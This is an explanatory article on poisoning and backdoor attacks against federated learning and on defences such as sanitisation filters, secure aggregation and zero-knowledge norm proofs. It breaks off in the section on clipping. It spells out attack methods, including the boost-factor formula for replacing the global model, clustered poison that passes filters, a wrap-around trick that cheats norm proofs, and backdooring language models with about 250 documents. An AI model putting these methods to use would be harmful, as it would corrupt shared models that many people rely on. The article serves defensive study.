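# Defences against poisoned contributions in distributed machine learning, and what they assume about the participants

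## How distributed training works and how a participant can poison it

Federated learning trains a single machine-learning model on data that stays with its many owners. Phones, hospitals, banks or volunteers' computers each train a copy of the model on their own data and send back only the resulting changes to the model. A central computer merges these changes into the shared model and sends it out again, often for thousands of rounds. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, named the method and introduced its standard algorithm. They worked at Google and had phones in mind, since people's photos and typed text are useful for training but private. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, report that Google uses the method in its Gboard keyboard, and that Apple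 uses it for keyboard suggestions and to recognise "Hey Siri". Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, report that the Chinese bank WeBank uses it to predict credit risk.

Researchers call the participants clients and the central computer the server. Because the server never receives the clients' data, it cannot check directly whether a client has trained on that data as agreed. A malicious client can send changes that damage the shared model or plant hidden behaviour in it. Practical defences therefore rely on indirect signs, and each assumes something about what an honest client's contribution looks like.

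### One round of federated averaging

A model of this kind is a long list of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them in small steps to reduce the model's errors on a set of examples. The gradient, which is the slope of the error with respect to each parameter, determines the direction of each step.

A round of federated averaging, the algorithm of McMahan and colleagues, begins when the server picks some of the clients and sends them the current global model, $w_t$. Each chosen client $k$ trains it further on its own $n_k$ examples, usually with many small steps, and arrives at a local model $w_k$. It then sends the server its update, the difference $\Delta_k = w_k - w_t$. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more examples, and moves the global model by the result:

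$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta\,\frac{\sum_k n_k \Delta_k}{\sum_k n_k}$$

The server's learning rate $\eta$ scales the step. When $\eta = 1$, the new global model is the weighted average of the local models.

Suppose three clients train a model with one parameter, currently 2.0. Clients A and B have 100 examples each, and C has 200. Local training changes the parameter to 2.4 on A, 2.3 on B and 1.9 on C, so the updates are +0.4, +0.3 and −0.1. Their average, weighted by number of examples, is (100 × 0.4 + 100 × 0.3 − 200 × 0.1) / 400 = 0.125, so the global model's parameter becomes 2.125. Training a real model repeats this calculation for every parameter.

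Averaging the parameters of separately trained networks does not always produce a useful model. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognising networks that had started from different random parameters, they got a bad model. When the two had started from the same parameters, the average performed better than either network. In federated averaging, all clients start each round from the same parameters. The method also reduces communication. In their 2016 test on next-word prediction, with social-network posts grouped by author, it reached a set accuracy in 35 rounds, while taking a single gradient step per round needed 820. Federated averaging needs fewer rounds because each client takes many steps locally, but the server receives only the result and cannot retrace those steps.

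### Poisoned data, poisoned updates and backdoors

In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training examples but not the training process. For example, an attacker might swap the labels on some images, so that the client's software computes a correct update from false data. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the client's software and can alter the update before sending it, or make one up without training. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) introduced model poisoning. Its attacker, who might have infected a phone with malware, chooses the data, the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and the final values in the update, and can change all of these from one round to the next.

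That freedom greatly reduces the number of participants an attacker needs to control. In their 2018 word-prediction experiment with 80,000 participants, 8 malicious participants using model poisoning were enough to make the global model produce the target word half the time on sentences the attacker had picked, whereas data poisoning needed 400.

An attacker with full control of a client can change an update in any way that poisoned data could, so a defence that withstands arbitrary updates also withstands poisoned data, as Avent and colleagues point out. Much of the theory therefore assumes the worst case, where a malicious client can send anything. Researchers call such a client "Byzantine". Avent and colleagues suspect that this assumption is too pessimistic when attackers can tamper only with the data, and that a defence designed for these weaker attackers might then do better.

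Attackers also have different goals. An untargeted attack lowers the model's overall accuracy or prevents training from converging. A backdoor changes the model's behaviour only on inputs the attacker chooses and leaves its ordinary accuracy intact. The trigger may be a small mark added to an image or a feature that occurs naturally. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained image classifiers to label cars with a racing stripe as birds, so an unaltered photograph of such a car triggers the error. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a backdoored keyboard model that might complete "my favorite restaurant is" with the name of a particular restaurant.

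Researchers disagree about whether untargeted attacks or backdoors are worse. Khan and colleagues rank backdoors as much weaker because they affect only a fraction of inputs. Sun and colleagues stress that untargeted attacks are easier to notice because they lower overall accuracy, whereas the defender usually does not know which backdoor to look for. The second point seems more important for a server that relies mainly on an accuracy test. The two categories can also overlap. An attack that ruins the model for one group of clients and spares the rest is untargeted for that group but looks much like a backdoor to the server.

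### Why plain averaging gives no protection

Suppose that client A in the three-client example is malicious and wants the parameter at 5.0, a change of +3.0. A holds a quarter of the examples, so the average will divide its update by four, and it sends +12. The server computes (100 × 12 + 100 × 0.3 − 200 × 0.1) / 400 = 3.025 and moves the global model to 5.025. The two honest clients, which hold three quarters of the data, have shifted the result by 0.025.

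Sun and colleagues write this in general form. If client 1 wants to install a model $w^*$, it sends

$$\Delta_1 = \beta\,(w^* - w_t), \qquad \beta = \frac{\sum_k n_k}{\eta\, n_1}$$

where $\beta$ is the boost factor. Put into the averaging formula, the boost cancels the client's small weight exactly, and the new global model is

$$w_{t+1} = w^* + \eta\,\frac{\sum_{k \neq 1} n_k \Delta_k}{\sum_k n_k}$$

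With 30 clients of equal size and $\eta = 1$, as in their experiments, $\beta$ is 30. The attacker multiplies its update by 30 and the server divides by 30, so the new global model is the attacker's model plus one thirtieth of the sum of the 29 honest updates. Late in training, those honest updates are small because the global model already suits most clients, so the replacement is nearly complete. Early in training, they are larger and partly undo the replacement.

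Adding honest clients does not help, because with 3,000 clients in the round the attacker can multiply its update by 3,000. An average does not limit the influence of a single term, so one malicious client can in principle set the global model's parameters to any values it chooses. The server also cannot verify $n_k$, so if it relies on the number of examples each client reports, a client can increase its weight by overstating that number.

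How much damage this does in practice is less clear than the algebra. In 2018 Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that one attacker, selected in a single round, could bring the global model to 100% accuracy on the backdoor task. In 2019 Sun and colleagues tried the attack on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with a backdoor that made the model read certain writers' sevens as ones. Honest clients could hold correctly labelled examples of the targeted sevens, and their training worked against the backdoor. Even without any defence, the attack weakened once malicious clients made up less than 1% of the total. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) also notes that a lone attacker's backdoor may fade over later rounds, and calls one-off replacement of the model highly effective but less realistic than slow poisoning by several clients. Boosting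 also gives an update a conspicuously large norm (length), so an early defence was clipping, which shrinks any update that exceeds a set norm.

### Honest clients whose data differ

Malicious updates would be easy to tell from honest ones if honest updates all looked alike. They would look roughly alike if the training examples were assigned to clients at random. For any given parameters, each client's expected error would then equal the error on the whole dataset, and the clients' gradients would differ only by chance. Statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed, or IID. Real clients collect their own data, which is almost never IID.

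When phones train a keyboard model together, a phone whose owner writes in Finnish shifts the parameters towards Finnish word endings, and one whose owner writes in Portuguese shifts them in a different direction. Both owners are honest, but if only a few owners write in Finnish, their phones' updates will stand out from the rest. Data from hospitals differ in more ways at once. *Automating aggregation strategy selection in federated learning* (2026) uses retinal images from hospitals in several regions, which vary with the imaging device, the patients and the clinical protocol.

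Avent and colleagues sort such differences by what varies:

- the inputs, as when people write the same words with different strokes;
- the frequency of the labels, since kangaroos turn up only in Australia and in zoos;
- the look of a given label, since a parked car in winter is under snow in some places and not in others;
- the right label for a given input, since the likeliest next word depends on who is typing and where;
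- the sheer quantity of data.

The fourth of these goes deepest, because no single model can then be right for everyone.

Few public datasets come already divided among real clients, so researchers mostly divide up an ordinary dataset themselves. This artificial division can affect training differently from a natural one. In a 2016 experiment, McMahan and colleagues sorted images of handwritten digits by label and distributed them so that most clients held images of only two digits. One version of federated averaging then needed 229 rounds to reach 99% accuracy, compared with 20 when the images were shuffled first. But when they trained a model on Shakespeare's plays, with each speaking role as a client, it needed 41 rounds with the natural division and 192 with the shuffled one. They attributed this to a few roles having very many lines.

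Most experiments now use a single number to set how much clients' data differ. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, drew each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of proportions that add up to one. Its concentration parameter, $\alpha$, controls how uneven the mixes are, from a single class per client as $\alpha$ approaches zero to the same mix for every client as it grows very large. They divided 50,000 photographs in ten classes among 100 clients, 500 each. With five clients per round, accuracy fell to around 35% on the most uneven divisions, compared with 86% when training on the pooled photographs. When the server carried part of the previous rounds' updates into each new one, a technique called momentum, accuracy rose above 75%. Part of the loss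 therefore came from the plain averaging rule, not only from the uneven data.

Recent experiments tend to use values of $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 1. *Does Federated Training Degrade Explainability?* (2026), which divides forged images among five clients, is typical in testing 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0. At 0.1 a client may hold almost nothing but one type of forgery. At 1.0 the clients still differ considerably, although the paper describes them as close to uniform. By the formula for the distribution, a client's share of a category then averages 20% with a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. A defence tested at $\alpha = 1$ may have faced mild or severe differences between clients, because papers apply $\alpha$ differently. Hsu and colleagues divide it across their ten classes, so their 1.0 gives each class a parameter of 0.1, while the forgery study gives the full $\alpha$ to every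 client.

A more basic objection is that a Dirichlet division by label changes only how often each class occurs. *FedAgain* (2026), a study of kidney-stone recognition, uses this division to represent hospitals that specialise in rare conditions. The division does that well enough, but it cannot represent two hospitals with different cameras. In *Federated Dataset Simulation*, Siomos, Ngo and colleagues (2026) grouped images by visual similarity, without looking at the labels, and gave each group to one client. On a standard image collection with 20 clients, the average Fréchet inception distance between clients' images was 201, compared with 49 for a Dirichlet division at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 13 for a random one. Most tests of defences have used the label division, so they cover only one of the ways honest clients differ. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems*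 (2026) points out that some benchmark collections, such as LEAF, do keep the natural divisions.

### Millions of phones or a few hospitals

What an attacker can do and what the server can know depend on who the clients are. In cross-device training, the clients are phones or other small devices. Avent and colleagues give typical orders of magnitude for this setting. The population is a million to ten billion devices, and the server selects 50 to 5,000 of them per round for 500 to 10,000 rounds. Five per cent or more of the selected devices drop out because their battery runs low or they lose wi-fi. The server cannot contact a particular phone, and a phone that has taken part once will probably not do so again in the same training run.

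Cross-silo training usually involves between 2 and 100 organisations, such as hospitals or banks. They are nearly always available, the server can identify each one, and all of them usually take part in every round.

A single malicious phone is close to harmless in most runs. If the server picks 1,000 of ten million phones in each of 1,000 rounds, any given phone has about a one in ten chance of taking part. An attacker would need to control 10,000 phones to average one per round. If ten hospitals train a model together with equal weight, a single malicious hospital has a tenth of the weight in every round, and it can watch how the global model responds and adjust what it sends. However, its partners know who it is, and the server can compare its current update with its earlier ones.

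### What secure aggregation hides from the server

Keeping data on the phone is not enough to keep it private, because the updates leak information about it. McMahan and colleagues give the example of a simple model with one input per word, where the non-zero entries of a client's gradient show exactly which words the user has typed. In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) proposed secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server learn the sum of the updates but not any individual update.

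Clients add noise that cancels in the sum. Suppose clients B and C have updates of +0.3 and −0.1 and secretly agree on a random number, say 57.2. B adds it and sends 57.5, and C subtracts it and sends −57.3. Neither number reveals the client's update on its own, but their sum is 0.2, the true total. Practical protocols do this between many pairs of clients and use arithmetic that wraps around, so that a masked number looks entirely random. They can also correct the sum when a client drops out partway through.

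Plain averaging still works under secure aggregation because it needs only the sum, but most defences need more. The server cannot see that A sent +12 when the others sent fractions. It sees only that the total has jumped and cannot tell which client caused it. Avent and colleagues list among the protocol's limits that it cannot make clients submit well-formed inputs. Secure aggregation rules out any defence that has to inspect individual updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues concluded in 2018 that it rules out any search for anomalous updates, but that is too broad, because a client can in principle attach a cryptographic proof that its hidden update stays within certain bounds.

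### Where a defence can act

A server can defend against A's update of +12 at several points. Before accepting the update, it can require evidence that the client's data or training was valid, or test the update on its own examples and reject it if the model gets worse. It can limit the update's size so that A contributes no more than, for example, +0.5, however large the original was. When it combines the updates, it can replace the average with a rule that a single extreme value cannot shift far, such as the median, which is +0.3 for updates of +12, +0.3 and −0.1. It can also keep a record across rounds and trust a client less if its past updates were unusual.

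Surveys divide the field somewhat differently. Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, group defences by whether they act on the training data, the local updates, the global model or the server's coordination. Khan and colleagues add repairs made after training, and find that most defences run on the server and process updates before it combines them. Secure aggregation and differences between honest clients both hinder defences at that stage. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, warn that such differences undermine robust combining rules. Even in the toy example, the honest updates of B and C point in opposite directions. Keeping a record across rounds also requires clients to return under the same name, which hospitals do but phones mostly do not.

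## Checking data and updates before they are accepted

A server can test a contribution before averaging it without knowing the client's history, so this defence works even with phones that take part only once. Programmers call this input validation. The software rejects any input that breaks one of its rules. In federated learning, the rules can apply to a client's training examples, to the form of the update that reaches the server, or to the values inside an update that secure aggregation hides.

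### Screening training examples

Data sanitisation removes suspicious examples before training begins. It assumes that poisoned examples that closely resemble clean data cannot change the model much, so an attacker who wants to do damage has to use examples that stand out.

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, worked out how much protection this gives. They studied classifiers that sort examples into two classes, such as spam and ordinary email. Each example is a vector $x$ of numbers, for instance word counts, with a label $y$. The average of all examples with the same label is the centroid of that class, $\mu_y$, and $\mu_{-y}$ is the centroid of the other class. A sphere filter keeps an example if it lies close enough to its own centroid. A slab filter measures the distance only along the line between the two centroids:

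$$\|x-\mu_y\|_2 \le r_y, \qquad |\langle x-\mu_y,\ \mu_y-\mu_{-y}\rangle| \le s_y$$

The defender chooses the thresholds $r_y$ and $s_y$ and trains on the examples that pass both filters.

Testing such a filter against known attacks leaves open whether a better attack exists. Steinhardt and colleagues instead computed a limit on the damage from any attack. Suppose the attacker adds $\epsilon n$ examples to a clean dataset $D_c$ of $n$ examples. Let $\ell$ be the loss (the measure of error that training reduces), $L$ the total loss on a dataset, and $F$ the region that the filters accept. For any model $\theta$, define

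$$U(\theta) = \frac{1}{n} L(\theta; D_c) + \epsilon \max_{(x,y)\in F} \ell(\theta; x, y)$$

The second term treats every poisoned example as the worst one the filters would accept. Training picks the model with the lowest total loss, so that model's loss on clean and poisoned examples together, divided by $n$, cannot exceed the smallest value of $U$. Loss is never negative, so the loss on the clean examples alone, also divided by $n$, cannot exceed that value either.

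The argument holds only for a loss simple enough for training to find the true minimum, which rules out neural networks. It also assumes that the dataset is large enough for results on training data to carry over to new data, and that the filters do not remove clean examples that matter to the model.

In the 2017 experiments, some datasets were well protected and others hardly at all. For images of handwritten ones and sevens, the certified limit on the error rate was 7% even after an attacker added 30% poisoned examples, and for photographs of dogs and fish it was 10%. Film reviews were much less well protected. With only 3% poison, Steinhardt and colleagues raised the error rate in classifying reviews as positive or negative from 12% to 23%. The reviews contained 89,527 distinct words, many of them irrelevant to the verdict, so the attacker could vary the poisoned examples a great deal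 and still have them accepted.

These figures assume that the filters use the centroids of the clean data. A real defender has to estimate the centroids from data that already contain the poison. With 5% poison or less, the image datasets were still safe. With 30%, the poisoned examples shifted the centroids and rotated the slab, so that examples far outside the original region passed the filters and the error on the digits reached 40%.

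A year later, the same researchers found in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) that small amounts of poison could defeat realistic filters too. They tested the sphere, the slab and three other filters. One of these discards examples that a first model fits badly, another discards those that depart from the main patterns of variation in the data, and the third discards those that lie far from their nearest neighbours. Each filter discarded the most unusual 5% of each class, and the attacker could add 3%. The older attacks they tested all failed because their designers had not taken filters into account.

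The new attacks placed poisoned examples close together, so that each one had near neighbours and looked ordinary. They also searched only within the accepted region for the most damaging examples. The attacks raised the error on spam from 3% to 24%, and on film reviews from 12% to 29%. Koh and colleagues proved that, for common linear classifiers and a fixed accepted region, two distinct poisoned examples, one per class and repeated as often as necessary, can have the same effect as a more varied set. An attacker can therefore cluster the poison in these cases without reducing the damage it does.

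Their attacker knew both the clean training data and the test data, which a real one might not. No person looked at the examples, and some of the poisoned "emails" might not have corresponded to any grammatical sentence. Poisoned photographs are harder to spot. *Witches' Brew* (2020) reports that, in a test on small colour photographs, an outlier filter that removed 500 images caught 248 poisoned ones on average, while removing 500 at random would have caught 200.

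### How few poisoned documents a language model needs

These experiments measured poison as a percentage of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that this is the wrong measure, because the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays nearly constant as models and their training data grow. Measuring by percentage had made poisoning look less practical for larger models, since even 0.1% of a large language model's training text would be a huge number of documents.

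The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones trained on proportionally more text. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 documents to this text to create a backdoor, which would make the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The result was similar for fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows. When the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples still largely determined whether the attack succeeded.

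This is a problem for filters that discard a fixed share of the strangest documents. If a filter catches 90% of the poison, the attacker needs 2,500 documents instead of 250. That is still only 0.0016% of the largest training set, so a defender would need a filter that catches almost all of the poison.

The experiment does not rule out such a filter. Random gibberish is probably easy to detect, and the researchers chose it because they could measure its effect during training. They got a similar result with a less conspicuous backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, but further training on clean text gradually weakened it. They did not test whether the backdoors would survive realistic safety training. They also trained each model in one place. Federated averaging weights each client's update by its share of the examples, so 250 documents on a single client could well have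 less effect.

### Who can screen data that the server never sees

The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) points out that these filters require access to the training data, and that a few also require clean examples for comparison. In federated learning, only the client has that access. A hospital can screen its own scans before training, which protects it if an outsider has tampered with its archive or a supplier has delivered mislabelled images, but a malicious hospital will skip the screening. The server can tell clients which filter and thresholds to use, but it cannot verify that they comply.

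Screening on the client helps honest participants whose data someone else has poisoned, but each client sees only its own data. If an attacker spreads 250 poisoned documents over 250 clients, each client has a single odd document and little reason to suspect a pattern.

### Checks on the form of an update

Without secure aggregation, the server does see each update and can check it as it would any other message from an untrusted computer. The usual checks need very little computation:

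- **Dimensions.** The update must contain one number for every parameter, arranged in the same layers as the model. Numerical software sometimes stretches an array of the wrong shape to fit, so a mismatch can corrupt many parameters without an error message.
- **Data types.** A 16-bit floating-point number cannot exceed 65,504, and larger results become infinite. The file format matters as well, because some formats for storing models, such as Python's pickle, can run code when a program opens them. A safe server accepts only formats that hold nothing but numbers.
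- **Invalid numbers.** Computers represent the result of calculations such as 0/0 by a special value, NaN ("not a number"). Adding anything to NaN gives NaN, so one such entry from one client destroys that parameter for everyone.
- **Value ranges.** The server can reject updates with implausibly large entries. It can also cap $n_k$, the number of examples a client reports.
- **Timeliness.** An update describes a change to a particular version of the global model and may be wrong for a later one. The server can require each update to carry the current round number, and refuse late or repeated ones.

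Many of the problems these checks catch are probably accidental, such as a crashed training run or an outdated app. The checks still matter for security, because without them a malicious client could ruin the model with a single NaN. Gauntlet, a system for training language models on strangers' computers, also begins by checking whether participants are on time and synchronised with the others.

In the three-client example, malicious client A sent an update of +12. That update has the right dimension and type, is a valid number and arrives on time, so only a limit on the range of values would stop it. Such a limit is harder to set for updates than for data. In the datasets that Koh and colleagues used, the brightness of a pixel lies between 0 and 1, and an email cannot contain a word a negative number of times, so no honest example breaks these limits. No similar rule determines how far a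 parameter may move in one round, so the server has to choose the limit, usually based on what clients have sent before.

### Attestation of the client's software

Attestation checks the program that produced the update. A security chip in the client's device computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the running software. It uses a secret key to sign the fingerprint together with a random number the server has just sent, so that an attacker cannot reuse an old signature. The server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved program. The approved program must also sign the update, because otherwise an attacker could attest one program and send the output of another. For phones, Apple and Google offer simpler services that let a server check whether it is communicating with a genuine copy of an app.

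Attestation prevents an attacker from scaling or inventing updates, but an attested client can still train on false data. This restriction could matter a lot, since attackers limited to data poisoning needed 50 times as many participants as attackers without that limit in the 2018 word-prediction experiment of Bagdasaryan and colleagues. Attestation could also make clients run a data filter, although a keyboard app cannot detect whether a person or a script typed the text it learns from.

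The method requires trusting the chip's manufacturer and trusting that the chip will keep its key secret. In federated learning the possible attacker often owns the device and can open it, and researchers have repeatedly extracted keys from protected hardware they had physical access to. Requiring such chips also excludes honest clients with older devices. A group of hospitals can agree to buy suitable machines, but a project that relies on volunteers' computers mostly has to accept whatever machines the volunteers have.

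### Adding up numbers that no server can see

Under secure aggregation, the server cannot inspect the values in an individual update, so either the client has to prove that they are acceptable or the server has to accept them unchecked.

Such proofs are easiest to follow in a design with several servers. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh (2017) described *Prio*, a system for collecting statistics in which every client splits its value into random-looking pieces, called shares, and sends one to each server. All arithmetic wraps around at a prime number, as hours do on a clock. With the prime 101, the number after 100 is 0, and −1 is the same as 100.

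Suppose clients B and C have updates of +0.3 and −0.1. They multiply these by ten to get whole numbers, 3 and −1, and the two servers then find the sum in three steps:

1. B picks a random number, say 57, and sends it to the first server. It sends 47 to the second, because 57 + 47 = 104, which wraps around to 3. C sends 20 and 80, which add up to 100, the same as −1.
2. Each server adds up the shares it has received. The first gets 57 + 20 = 77. The second gets 47 + 80 = 127, which wraps around to 26.
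3. The servers publish these totals. Their sum is 103, which wraps around to 2, so the sum of the updates is 0.2.

Each server receives only random numbers, although the two could recover every update by combining their shares. A malicious client can still ruin the result, because it can send shares of any number and neither server will detect it.

### Proving that a hidden update is within a limit

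A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about a hidden value is true without revealing anything else about that value. For model updates, the statement is usually that the update's norm is within a limit, because this restricts how far one client can move the model.

Suppose client B's model has two parameters and its update is (0.3, −0.1), or (3, −1) after scaling. The limit on the norm is 0.5, or 5 after scaling, so the squared norm may be at most 25. B's squared norm is 3² + (−1)² = 10, which leaves 15 to spare. B proves that it has kept to the limit as follows:

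1. It writes both numbers in binary, 10 as 01010 and 15 as 01111, and sends the servers shares of every digit as well as shares of the update.
2. The servers check that each digit $v$ really is 0 or 1, by testing whether $v(v-1) = 0$.
3. They check that the first binary number equals the sum of the squared entries.
4. They check that the two binary numbers add up to 25.

A client with a squared norm of 26 would need a second number of −1. This equals 100 modulo 101, but five binary digits can only represent numbers up to 31, so the proof would fail.

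The servers carry out all these checks on shares. Addition is simple, because each server can add its own shares separately. Multiplication is harder, so Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh have the client do most of it. The client records its multiplications in three polynomials: $f$ passes through all the first factors, $g$ through all the second factors, and $h$ through the products. If every product is correct, $f \cdot g = h$ everywhere. If any product is wrong, $f \cdot g$ and $h$ are different polynomials and can agree at only a few points. The servers compare them at a random point the client could not predict.

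If a check uses $M$ multiplications and arithmetic modulo $p$, a cheating client escapes detection with probability at most $(2M+1)/p$. For two squarings and a modulus of 101, this bound is about 5%. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh suggest a modulus of about $2^{128}$, which makes the probability negligible.

A participant can still cheat because the sum of squares can itself wrap around. The update (1.0, 0.1), or (10, 1) after scaling, has twice the permitted norm, but its squared norm is 100 + 1 = 101, which wraps around to 0 and passes the test. The older remedy is to make the participant prove, again with binary digits, that every entry is small. If each entry lies between −5 and 5, the sum of squares is at most 50 and cannot wrap around. For a model with millions of parameters, the participant must then send shares of many millions of digits.

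*PINE* (Rothblum, Omri and colleagues, 2023) provides a more efficient remedy. The servers multiply each entry of the update by a random number, which is 0 half the time and otherwise −1 or 1, and the client proves that the sum of the results is small. Under the toy limit, every permitted update gives a sum between −7 and 7. The cheating update (10, 1) gives at least 9 or at most −9 whenever the multiplier of its first entry is not 0, so each test catches it half the time. Its chance of passing 20 tests is less than one in a million.

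An honest client's update occasionally fails one of these tests, so PINE requires it to pass only three quarters of them and hides which ones it failed. The number of tests does not depend on the size of the model, so the relative overhead falls as models grow. Rothblum and colleagues calculate that the proof adds 22% to the data a client sends for a model with 10,000 parameters and 0.13% for one with 10 million. Proving that every entry is small adds more than 1,500% in both cases.

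### Proofs with a single server

Prio and PINE need at least two servers run by organisations that will not collude, so a company that runs the only server needs a different kind of proof.

In *RoFL* (2021), a client sends a cryptographic commitment to each parameter of its update. A commitment fixes a value without revealing it, and the server can add commitments together to confirm the total. The client proves that the committed values are within a limit on either the norm or the largest entry. For a model with 262,000 parameters, small by current standards, each client had to send 75 MB to prove that its update met the norm limit, 72 times the size of the plain update. Proving the limit on the largest entry took 51 MB.

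The server can save work by checking only a random sample of each update's entries, if it assumes that a harmful update must break the limit in at least 0.5% of its entries. About 3,700 checks then reduce the chance of missing such an update to one in 100 million. An attack that changes only a few parameters would probably go undetected.

In *EIFFeL* (2021), the clients check one another. Each client splits its update and its proof into shares for all the other clients, which verify them under the server's supervision. The system can enforce more varied rules than a norm limit, although some need public data to set their thresholds. The drawback is the amount of traffic, since in a round with 100 clients, each client must produce 99 shares, and every share has as many entries as the model has parameters.

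In *ACORN* (2023), Bell, Gascón and colleagues, mostly at Google, combined norm proofs with a faster form of secure aggregation. The server can check limits on an update's norm, largest entry and number of non-zero entries. According to *OLYMPIA* (2023), which compares the speed of aggregation protocols, ACORN's proofs require arithmetic with very large numbers. One version of ACORN detects cheating but does not guarantee that the round will produce a result, so a malicious client could force the server to start again.

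| System | What a client proves | Cost | Trust required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prio, by Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh | Any rule that additions and multiplications can express | Collection 5.7 times slower than with no privacy, on five servers | One honest server for privacy, all honest for valid results |
| *RoFL* | Limit on the norm or the largest entry | 48 to 72 times the traffic of a plain update | One server, with secure aggregation |
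| *EIFFeL* | Norm limits and more varied rules | Traffic grows with the number of clients | One server, and a cap on the number of malicious clients |
| ACORN, by Bell and colleagues | Limits on the norm, the largest entry or the number of non-zero entries | Arithmetic with very large numbers | One server, with secure aggregation |
| PINE, by Rothblum and colleagues | Exact limit on the norm | 0.13% to 22% more traffic than secret sharing alone | Two servers that do not collude |

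The overheads in the table are not directly comparable. RoFL's figure includes hiding the update, whereas PINE's covers only the proof and not the secret sharing, which alone takes 64 bits per parameter. Even so, PINE seems to have a much lower overhead for large models, but it requires a second, independent organisation that is willing to run a server.

Researchers have recently tried to give single-server systems similar advantages. In *Armadillo* (2025), each client proves that it has encrypted its update correctly and that the update's norm and largest entry are within limits. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) goes further and has clients prove that their updates all have nearly the same norm. It also ties each proof to the current training round, so that a client cannot reuse an old one.

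*Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) addresses the problem of clients using masks that don't match. When B adds 57.2 to its update and C subtracts 57.2, the masks cancel. If C subtracts 45.2 instead, the total is too high by 12, even though C's update is small. A check on the total can reveal that the masks do not cancel, but it cannot identify the client responsible. The protocol therefore requires each client to prove that its masks match those of its partners.

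### Standards and use

Mozilla tested Prio's approach for collecting statistics in the Firefox browser in 2018, and Apple and Google used it for their Covid-19 exposure notifications. These systems collected short lists of counts, which are far smaller than updates to a neural network.

The Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, is preparing a standard for this kind of collection. *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026) specifies how the clients and servers communicate. The responsible working group has reached consensus on the document, but it was still in its twentieth draft in October 2026. The proofs are in a companion document, *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026), which was still a draft in August 2026.

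Norm proofs for federated learning are less far along in standardization. Chen and Patton (2025), in *Private Inexpensive Norm Enforcement (PINE) VDAF*, proposed a standard version of PINE on behalf of Apple and Cloudflare. They last revised the draft in February 2025, and it has since expired without any formal standing. Developers who want hidden norm checks can therefore build on published protocols, but not yet on a finished standard.

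### Harmful updates that pass and honest ones that fail

A client can prove that a value is valid even when the value is false. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh give the example of a car that reports its speed. Prio can reject 100,000 km/h, but it has to accept 90 km/h from a car that is standing still. Similarly, if the server accepts update values between −0.5 and +0.5, malicious client A can no longer send +12, but it can send +0.5 in every round with a valid proof. A client that trains correctly on poisoned data may not come near the limit. Rothblum and colleagues acknowledge that no method can prevent model poisoning completely and that a norm limit only reduces its effect. To find out whether a small update is harmful, the server would have to test its effect on the model, for example by measuring the loss on trusted data.

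Limits can also exclude honest clients when the defender derives them from what most clients look like. Rules that follow from the meaning of the data or the message format do not carry this risk, since any client with working software can obey them. The guarantee of Steinhardt and colleagues assumes the filter removes no clean examples that matter. Suppose phones discard the 5% of messages furthest from the average of all users, and 2% of all messages are in Finnish. The filter could then remove every Finnish message, and the model would never learn the language. Average accuracy would barely change, so the defender might not notice.

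Norm limits do less harm to honest clients, because a client that knows the limit can shrink its update to fit. It loses some influence but still moves the model in the right direction. Ranges for individual values can do more harm. Suppose A is honest and the updates from A, B and C are +0.4, +0.3 and −0.1, with C holding half of all the examples. If past rounds had led the server to expect values between 0 and +0.5, it would reject C's update. The average of the other two would move the parameter from 2.0 to 2.35, whereas training on C's data alone would give 1.9. If C instead sent the nearest permitted value, 0, the parameter would still rise to 2.175, compared with 2.125 under plain averaging. A malicious client that sent +0.5 would pass the same check. Widening the range to between −0.5 and +0.5 would let C take part again, but an attacker could then push the parameter down as well as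 up.

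## Limiting the size of each client's update

Limiting an update's norm restricts how far a client can move the model, but the client can still choose the direction. The server needs no data of its own and, for most of these rules, no record of past rounds. Size limits are therefore easy to add, and many other defences include one. Size limits work well only if honest updates have roughly similar norms.

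### Rejecting, clipping, scaling and voting

The simplest rule discards every update $\Delta_k$ whose norm exceeds a limit $M$ and averages the rest. Clipping keeps the direction of an oversized update and shortens it to the limit:

$$\mathrm{clip}_M(\Delta_k) = \Delta_k \cdot \min\left(1,\ \frac{M}{\|\Delta_k\|}\right)$$

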